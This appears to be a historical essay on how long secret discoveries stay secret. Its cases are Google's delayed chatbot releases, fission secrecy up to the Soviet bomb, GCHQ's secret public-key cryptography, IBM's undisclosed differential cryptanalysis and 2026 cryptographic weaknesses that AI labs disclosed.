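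Other companies were also close. Meta released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Few people were interested. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". Character, the start-up that De Freitas and Shazeer founded in November 2021, released chatbots in 2022. So the public would have had a capable chatbot by about the end of 2022 whatever Google did, though perhaps not one that became as popular as ChatGPT.

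Google's decision to hold back LaMDA did little to slow the development of language models, because OpenAI was already building larger ones. It may have had a larger effect on investment. ChatGPT's success led Microsoft, Google and others to put far more money and staff into AI, a clear case of the demonstration effect. If LaMDA had been a comparable success in 2021, that investment could have started a year or so earlier. This is speculative, since LaMDA might have flopped like BlenderBot or been withdrawn like Tay.

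If there was an extra year, it is hard to find anyone who used it well. Google says it improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over time. But schools, newspapers and governments could not try the chatbot, so they had little idea what to prepare for.

### Google's return to the front

Google regained first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about two years and four months after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI soon passed it. Google retook the lead on November 18, 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the 147 models Epoch AI then tracked (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3 Pro*). Twenty-three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.2 scores 153.8 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.4, effectively another tie.

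Google's next main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked third on its release in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. In June, Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI and some Chinese models. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro that month, but between the release of 3.1 Pro and the end of September it released no model above Flash, its range of smaller and cheaper models.

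The new generation closed the gap at once. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to selected users on September 30, scored 53 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a revised version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). But Google again limited access to selected users, and by the time everyone else could use Carbon, on November 10, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) described its benchmark results as "then-industry leading".

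On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. It scored 61, one point more than Carbon, and ranked third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google is therefore very close to the frontier, but its latest spell in first place lasted at most three weeks.

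Google still holds models back, but for much less time than it used to. It kept Meena and LaMDA from the public for years. It gave selected users, including cybersecurity defenders, access to Argon and Carbon 13 days before each model's general release. Waiting longer would hurt Google far more now, because its competitors release new models every few weeks.

### Noam Shazeer and the movement of know-how

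Much of what the transformer's inventors knew in 2017 is in their paper. It credits Shazeer with proposing the scaled form of attention in the formula above and the use of several attention calculations in parallel. Anyone could learn both without hiring him. Yet in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. In June 2026 Shazeer left again, for OpenAI.

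Companies pay such sums for judgment and experience that papers don't contain and, Axios adds, because a famous researcher helps recruit others. Such experience has probably become more valuable since Google and its rivals started publishing less. Shazeer's move was not unusual. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work at Google DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic two days later. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading laboratories as a tightly connected ecosystem, hiring from the same small pool of people.

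The effect of one person's move is easy to exaggerate. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% after the two departures, but Google was back in first place on the Artificial Analysis index about four months later. OpenAI was already ahead of Google when Shazeer joined, so its later success is weak evidence of what Shazeer contributed. Shazeer has not publicly explained the move. Kahn reports that current and former employees say Google is still bureaucratic and averse to risk, the same complaints Shazeer made in 2021.

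Google could absorb these losses because it designs its own AI chips, pays for training with search profits, and has products with billions of users and an enormous copy of the web to train on. An internal document quoted in the court's opinion describes the main public alternative, which contains just over three billion documents, as much smaller. The start-ups founded by people who left Google had the know-how but not these assets. Suleyman's company, Inflection, raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced chips, but Microsoft hired Suleyman away in early 2024. Character had one of the transformer's inventors and a popular product, but within three years of its founding it was licensing its technology to Google. An originator with Google's computing power, money and staff can spend more than two years behind and still return to the front, but a company of Character's size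 could not count on surviving the same delay.

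## Nuclear fission and the attempts at secrecy, 1939 to 1949

Unlike Google's managers, who could decide for their whole company, the physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939 had no authority over anyone and needed laboratories in several countries to agree.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element about half as heavy. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. This splitting, called fission, releases a lot of energy for a single atom, but very little in everyday terms. Physicists urgently wanted to know whether fission also releases neutrons, because these could split more nuclei and keep the process going.

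Suppose each fission causes k further fissions on average, so that one fission leads to kⁿ after n rounds. After 50 rounds, a thousand fissions become about five if k is 0.9 and about 117,000 if k is 1.1. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so a chain reaction is possible only if each fission releases well over one neutron. The number is about 2.5, but nobody had measured it at the start of 1939.

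### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action" (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and some suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

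When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a chain reaction he considered unlikely, and Szilard by assuming it would work and taking precautions.

On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped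 the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

By then Fermi's and Szilard's teams at Columbia had independently found the same thing. The result convinced Szilard that "the world was headed for grief", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi found the idea repellent but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay printing.

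When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also expected the French to agree eventually to withhold their results, because the Americans could read the French results while the French could not read the unpublished American ones.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until publication seemed safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promptly agreed to support the plan. So did a group in Washington that was studying neutrons from uranium, and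 the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted both that fission could produce a devastating bomb and that secrecy would work, but he went along, which left only the French still to agree.

### Why the French published

Joliot-Curie's group replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported in February on the neutrons the Washington group had found. Szilard answered that these were just a few stray neutrons that appear seconds after fission, a harmless side effect. But on April 7 Joliot-Curie cabled that his opinion was "to publish now", and his group sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

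*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history by the physicist Henry Smyth, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to join the secrecy pact to a single letter that had appeared in an American journal. Weart, who drew on the French physicists' recollections, found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His group could hardly imagine everyone keeping to such an unprecedented pact, and if somebody else published first, the French might lose the credit and then the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany or the Soviet Union.

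These were sensible objections, and Szilard had made the plan look weaker than it was. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

At Columbia, the senior physicist George Pegram now decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers went to press. One refusal had been enough to end the attempt, because there was little point in withholding results that anyone could read in *Nature*. The French estimate appeared on April 22 and persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and start experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Official research programmes followed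 in both countries.

If the French had agreed to secrecy, a third group might have needed months to get the same results, but probably not years, since the discovery of fission was public and newspapers were already writing about chain reactions. Only Paris and Columbia were doing this kind of experiment, which required a powerful radioactive source and some ingenuity, and they were days apart. The delay would also have affected both sides, because the same paper alerted German officials and the British.

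### The second attempt, in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in neutral America kept publishing almost as before. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to act, but got only a suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper, in which he argued that there was a good chance of making a nuclear reactor, a machine that keeps a chain reaction going under control.

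A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi "really lost his temper". But Pegram, who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, changed his mind and asked Fermi not to publish.

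In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. Then the *Physical Review* of June 15 carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium. Making neptunium was the first step in the process Turner had described, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem.

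Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and withhold them from everyone else. Authors would eventually have their work printed, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee was screening all American fission research, with no government involvement. In 1946, as APS News (2024) recounts, the army asked for the release of withheld wartime research, and the papers on the discovery of plutonium appeared that year.

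Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who would have opposed censorship six months earlier, now felt that America was "essentially on a war basis". British scientists had already stopped publishing on fission. Breit could also work through a handful of editors, and he did not need the consent of a foreign competitor who expected to lose by agreeing.

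### Whether the silence on graphite misled Germany

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, measured neutron absorption in graphite and concluded that graphite was unsuitable as a moderator. The German project turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and could never get enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because it would have given the Germans a reason to doubt Bothe's. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, a leading member of the project, later blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment.

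Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. They reanalysed the experiment with modern data and found that air gaps had a negligible effect. Bothe's graphite contained impurities that absorbed neutrons, and he wrongly attributed much of the absorption to the carbon itself. But he was right that the graphite available to him was unsuitable.

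Other Germans did suspect impurities. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected them within a few months, and by March 1942 he had written that they explained part of Bothe's result. The army also acknowledged the impurities in its February 1942 review of the project, but judged it "practically impossible" to produce purer carbon.

Cost had shaped the choice from the beginning. In his first reports to the army, Heisenberg favoured enriched uranium with ordinary water, but enrichment was too expensive, which left heavy water or carbon. Making graphite requires coke, and German steel and aluminium plants were desperately short of it. By early 1942 the army would support nuclear research only if it would lead to an application in the foreseeable future. Park and colleagues therefore see the decision against graphite as reasonable for a country with Germany's shortages.

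They also show that the Americans came close to the same conclusion. Fermi ran a very similar test in January 1941 and could not explain the result. One manufacturer told Szilard that removing the impurity would take more research than it was willing to do. The Americans succeeded only after they found an unusually pure raw material and gave graphite the highest priority in the war economy. Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran on December 2, 1942.

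The dispute is not quite over. Few of the German manufacturer's records are available, and in 1947 one of its managers told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Fermi's figure also happened to match Heisenberg's prediction, so seeing it in print might have led the Germans to check Bothe's samples sooner. But Hanle found the impurities without Fermi's help, and the army still rejected graphite. The silence probably kept the German project confused for some months at most. It may have confused the British as much, because they also considered carbon an unlikely choice.

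A working reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb. The historian Mark Walker argues that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because its officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for the war. Secretly recorded conversations among captured German physicists support this view, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

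### The silence that Georgy Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells this story in his 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Flerov had a personal reason to pay attention, since he had co-discovered a new kind of fission in 1940. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes accounts in which the lack of any American response to that discovery helped convince the Soviets.

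The clue was easy to find because American scientific bodies had publicly announced their voluntary censorship, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

It is much less certain whether Flerov's letter changed anything. Another physicist, Victor Maslov, had already asked for a military programme in his 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, and failed to get one. Peierls says it is unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that reports from Soviet spies turned the Kremlin's attention to the bomb.

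Even spy reports took a long time to have an effect. In July 1941 a British scientific committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Its report reached Moscow that October, but nobody acted on it. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that this was because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a modest research project in September 1942, after hearing about German work from another source. As late as May 1945 the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more staff for their main laboratory.

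Soviet physicists also did not depend entirely on hints from abroad. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had been working on the theory of chain reactions since 1939. One of their starting points was a paper that Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should.

### How long the American monopoly lasted

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, a lag of 1,505 days, or just over four years. American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to a University of Maryland dissertation by Houghton. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so it was late by his schedule.

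The Soviet effort changed most after Hiroshima showed the world that the bomb worked. Two weeks after the city's destruction, Stalin made the Soviet bomb project the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. Soviet leaders had known for nearly four years that British scientists thought a bomb possible, but had responded with only a small laboratory project. This is one of the clearest demonstration effects in history, although proof that the bomb worked wasn't the only cause. Hiroshima also showed Stalin that the Americans had a weapon he lacked, and the end of the war freed people and factories for the work.

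An American announcement was enough to make the Soviet government act on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. Soviet physicists had recommended a programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing while he waited for the first Soviet atomic test. He ordered draft decrees as soon as President Truman announced early in 1950 that America would build a hydrogen bomb, nearly three years before America tested a full-scale design.

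The Smyth Report came out in August 1945, within days of the bombings. Peierls says that such public information, along with secret information, helped Soviet scientists choose among the possible approaches. Historians have not quantified the time it saved. By then Kurchatov had much more detailed information from Klaus Fuchs and other spies, so the report was probably most useful as confirmation. It was also easier to use because anyone could read it, whereas Kurchatov had to hide the stolen documents from most of his staff.

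*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The committee's staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. They accepted that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb unaided. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported that, "according to some estimates", the spies saved about two years.

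Both figures are rough. The committee had no access to Soviet records and did not know about all the spies. *Studies in Intelligence*, a CIA journal, did not describe one of them, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. The committee also gave great weight to what Fuchs had revealed about enriching uranium, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so this cannot have brought the 1949 test forward. In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein considers the time saved hard to quantify at all, because Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work themselves.

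However good the spies' information was, the Soviet project still needed uranium, and in August 1945 the government did not know where it would get enough. A search party had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Most of the early supply then came from mines in Eastern Europe, where about 200,000 people eventually worked. Finishing one task early speeds up a project only if the rest of the project is waiting for that task, so while uranium was short, some of the spies' information may have saved effort without making the project finish sooner.

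If espionage saved the Soviets 18 to 24 months, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between February and August 1951, still well before 1953. American forecasters must therefore have erred mainly by underestimating Soviet physics and Stalin's willingness to spend on the bomb while his country lay in ruins.

### What secrecy delayed, and for whom

The Allied secret that mattered most in Germany may have been the MAUD committee's conclusion that a bomb was feasible, rather than anything about graphite. Holloway notes that this conclusion reached Washington and Moscow but never Berlin. Seven months after the committee reached it, the German army handed its own project to a civilian ministry because it expected no decisive result during the war. News of the British view might have changed that decision, but it could not have supplied the coke Germany lacked, and Heisenberg mentioned only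 a very small sum when the armaments minister asked what he needed. Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that Allied secrecy worked.

Secrecy failed to keep the main ideas from the Soviet Union. Security officers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, caught none of the spies there. But generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had never needed the secret to last forever. In Wellerstein's account, they wanted to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, and they valued industrial know-how that was hard to write down. Soviet engineers had to work out much of this know-how themselves, and problems with their first plutonium-producing reactor forced them to shut it down for a year. Secrecy probably added to the four years the Soviet Union took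 to match the American bomb, although nobody can say by how much.

During its monopoly, which ended when the Soviet bomb exploded in 1949, the United States neither attacked the Soviet Union nor reached an agreement with it about the bomb. Holloway found that between Hiroshima and the opening of United Nations talks in June 1946, the two governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for their relations. When the Americans proposed international control, Stalin suspected a scheme to make their monopoly permanent.

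## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret and invented again

The Soviet bomb project had help from spies and the news from Hiroshima, so nobody can say how long it would have taken without them. Public-key cryptography is a cleaner test. British government mathematicians worked out its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Within a few years, American academics worked them out independently.

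### The problem of sharing keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s the sender and the recipient had to share a key in advance, for example by courier. An embassy can manage this, but a large network can't, because each pair of users needs its own key. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users need 499,500 keys. Diffie and Hellman (1976) point out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that businesses often deal with strangers and cannot wait for a courier before the first conversation.

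In a public-key system, each user has two keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to scramble a message, but only the owner's private key can unscramble it. The system is secure as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. It works like this with very small numbers:

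1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with a second number, 7.
2. The recipient then finds a private number d for which 7 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The answer happens to be 3 again, because 7 × 3 = 21.
3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the scrambled message.
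4. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides it by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper sees 33, 7 and 16, but needs the two primes to find the private number. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

### What GCHQ's mathematicians found

James Ellis worked for the communications security branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage their huge stocks of keys, but everyone assumed that secure communication required a shared secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was no incentive to look for something "so clearly impossible".

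Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a way to protect phone calls. The recipient adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, which is hard for anyone who didn't make the noise. Because the recipient takes part in the scrambling, the two sides need no shared secret. One night in bed Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work in a similar way, and within a few minutes he had proved that it could in principle. His proof used look-up tables far too big to build. He described the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

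Ellis considered his number theory weak and left the search for a practical method to others, who took almost four years to find one. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set out what is essentially RSA, except that the product of the two primes serves as both public numbers. Two months later Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, proposed a different scheme, in which a message passes between sender and recipient three times.

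Malcolm Williamson then found a simpler method that lets two people agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. He did not write it up until August 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* he said he had delayed partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory", since he could not prove that his earlier method was secure. It was also slow. He guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key.

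### The second discovery

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the idea of public keys at a conference in June 1976. In a longer paper that year, they added a method for agreeing on a key, which was the same as Williamson's except for one minor restriction. They credited Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, with a partial solution of a different kind. They did not have a satisfactory public-key system and described the problem as "still largely open". Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), solved it in a memo dated April 4, 1977, with the system named RSA after their initials.

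| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys are possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical system (RSA) | Cocks, November 20, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 4, 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | At most 2 years 4 months |

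The third lag is uncertain because Ellis says only that Williamson had the idea long before writing it up. Going by the documents alone, GCHQ came second, since Diffie and Hellman's manuscript reached the journal on June 3, about two months before Williamson finished his.

The public researchers also moved faster once they had the idea. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had RSA ten months after Diffie and Hellman's conference talk. Diffie and Hellman had made the problem public, so any interested mathematician could work on it, while Ellis could ask only colleagues with the right clearance. If GCHQ had published in 1970, somebody might well have found RSA before 1973.

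### Who built the industry

GCHQ got very little from its head start. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the idea because it was unsure the method was foolproof. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman patented their version and founded a company to sell it. *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a profile published by the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, credits Diffie and Hellman with the ideas behind most of the security protocols regularly used on the internet. Those ideas included digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Ellis's history does not mention signatures among GCHQ's inventions. When Diffie asked him about the discovery, Ellis told him "you people made much more of it than we did", according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

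GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report and shortly after his death on November 25. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list on December 16 that Ellis's history was online, and Cocks gave a public lecture two days later. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

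The secrecy had outlasted any obvious purpose by about 20 years. GCHQ may have wanted to hide how closely it was working with the NSA, according to LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*. Ellis gives a more general reason. Most scientists gain by publishing first, but government cryptographers gain by keeping adversaries ignorant, and they normally reveal a secret only after keeping it has clearly stopped being useful. Secrecy was GCHQ's normal way of working, and nobody there seems to have withheld public keys because they thought them dangerous to the world, which was Szilard's reason for withholding work on fission.

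It is hard to say how much the secrecy delayed the public. Publication in 1970 could have made the idea public up to six years earlier, but it probably would not have led to widespread use any sooner. Diffie and Hellman thought a revolution was near in 1976 because digital hardware had just become cheap enough for commercial use, and earlier publication would not have changed that timing.

### A secret that lasted 16 years

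IBM kept secret a powerful way to attack encryption systems, now called differential cryptanalysis, and outsiders took much longer to rediscover it. IBM's team knew of the method while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES grew out of a banking customer's request in the early 1970s for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer.

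DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, and each round mixes in part of a secret 56-bit key. Because those key bits are unknown, an analyst soon loses track of a single message. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. Combining messages a and b with the same key bits k leaves their difference unchanged, whatever the key: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. An analyst can then estimate how a known difference is likely to change from round to round, and gradually work out the key by comparing those estimates with the results for a huge number of message pairs.

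Coppersmith disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the technique by 1974 and had chosen the scrambling tables to resist it. IBM published the whole algorithm but, after discussions with the NSA, not the reasons for its design. Publishing those reasons would have revealed the technique and reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected that the silence concealed a deliberate weakness.

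Don Coppersmith had helped design DES and wanted to dispel that suspicion, but the mathematics supports him. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir (1991) broke an eight-round version of DES in under two minutes on a personal computer, but their method was slower than trying every key on the full 16 rounds. A later improvement still needed more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

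Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, and Eli Biham began this work in 1988 and presented it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's team knew the technique. Bert den Boer had also used some of the same ideas in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990.

### Why one rediscovery took longer

The number of researchers cannot explain the difference. Very few people outside government worked on cryptography in the mid-1970s, but they found public keys within a few years. Many more studied DES after 1977. Biham and Shamir describe an extensive literature in which nobody had reported a way to break DES with less than half the work of trying every key.

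Demand explains more. Ellis and the Stanford researchers both started from the problem of distributing keys. Armies had this problem first, and companies had it once they connected their computers. No business needed to break DES, but academics had good reason to try, because DES was the most widely used civilian encryption system and a successful attack would have made them well known.

Clues in published designs were probably not what mattered most, since outsiders took longer to find IBM's secret than GCHQ's. GCHQ had published nothing, while anyone could read the DES algorithm, and outsiders worked out several of its design rules by studying it. They still took 13 years from its adoption to find the technique behind those rules.

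A likely reason is that the designers of DES had made sure the technique worked poorly on it, so a researcher who tried something similar would have seen little sign of success. The breakthrough came soon after an easier target appeared in 1987, when the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL. Its creators described it as better than DES in several respects, but Den Boer broke the first version a year later with between 100 and 10,000 encryptions.

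FEAL also shows the downside of the secrecy. IBM's knowledge protected DES users, but other designers kept building ciphers without knowing about an attack that IBM and the NSA had understood for more than a decade. Agencies that knew about the attack could presumably have read the messages of anyone who relied on a cipher like FEAL.

### Research on simultaneous discovery

Sociologists were collecting cases of repeated discovery long before GCHQ's disclosure. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that an invention becomes likely once a society has the knowledge needed to make it.

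Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, reported on 264 cases of independent discovery. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, six had five, and 11 had six or more. About a fifth of the repeat discoveries came within a year, but about a third took ten years or longer. RSA was rediscovered after just over three years and differential cryptanalysis after 16, both within that range.

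Merton thought such lists understate how often a second discovery would occur, because scientists usually abandon a problem when somebody else publishes the answer. Because the earlier discovery was secret, Diffie and Hellman kept working on the problem, so their dates show how long independent rediscovery took.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because a list of repeated discoveries cannot include anything that only one person found. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) estimated how much might be missing by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The expected number of apples that exactly j people reach for is about 1,000/(e × j!), where e is about 2.718 and j! is 1 × 2 × ... × j. This gives 184 apples that two people reach for, 61 for three people and 15 for four, which is close to Merton's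 179, 51 and 17. It also gives 368 apples that only one person reaches for and 368 that nobody does.

In this model, if one person has found an apple, there is a 63% chance that at least one other person has found it too. That would leave a 37% chance of keeping a secret indefinitely. These odds are not a forecast, because real discoveries differ in difficulty and researchers crowd around whatever looks promising, which makes rediscovery much more likely in a popular field. The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same odds whether the second discovery comes three weeks after the first or 30 years after.

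The records are even worse for secret discoveries. If agencies follow the rule Ellis described, they disclose a discovery only after it has lost its value, often because outsiders have found it, so the secrets we know about tend to be the ones that didn't last. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. If its staff discovered something in 1975 that no outsider has found since, no list of discoveries includes it.

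### The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 are a new case of the same problem. The companies describe the weaknesses as flaws in the underlying mathematics that have always existed, and they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other government offices had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it.

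Besides their methods, the companies withheld the names of the affected systems and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders cannot calculate the lag between the two companies, though the phrase "in recent months" suggests that it was short. The companies also do not state whether they found exactly the same weaknesses. If they did not, the case is weaker evidence that a third laboratory would soon find them. Even an exact match would be only a partly reliable measure of how hard the discovery was, because both companies build similar models and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

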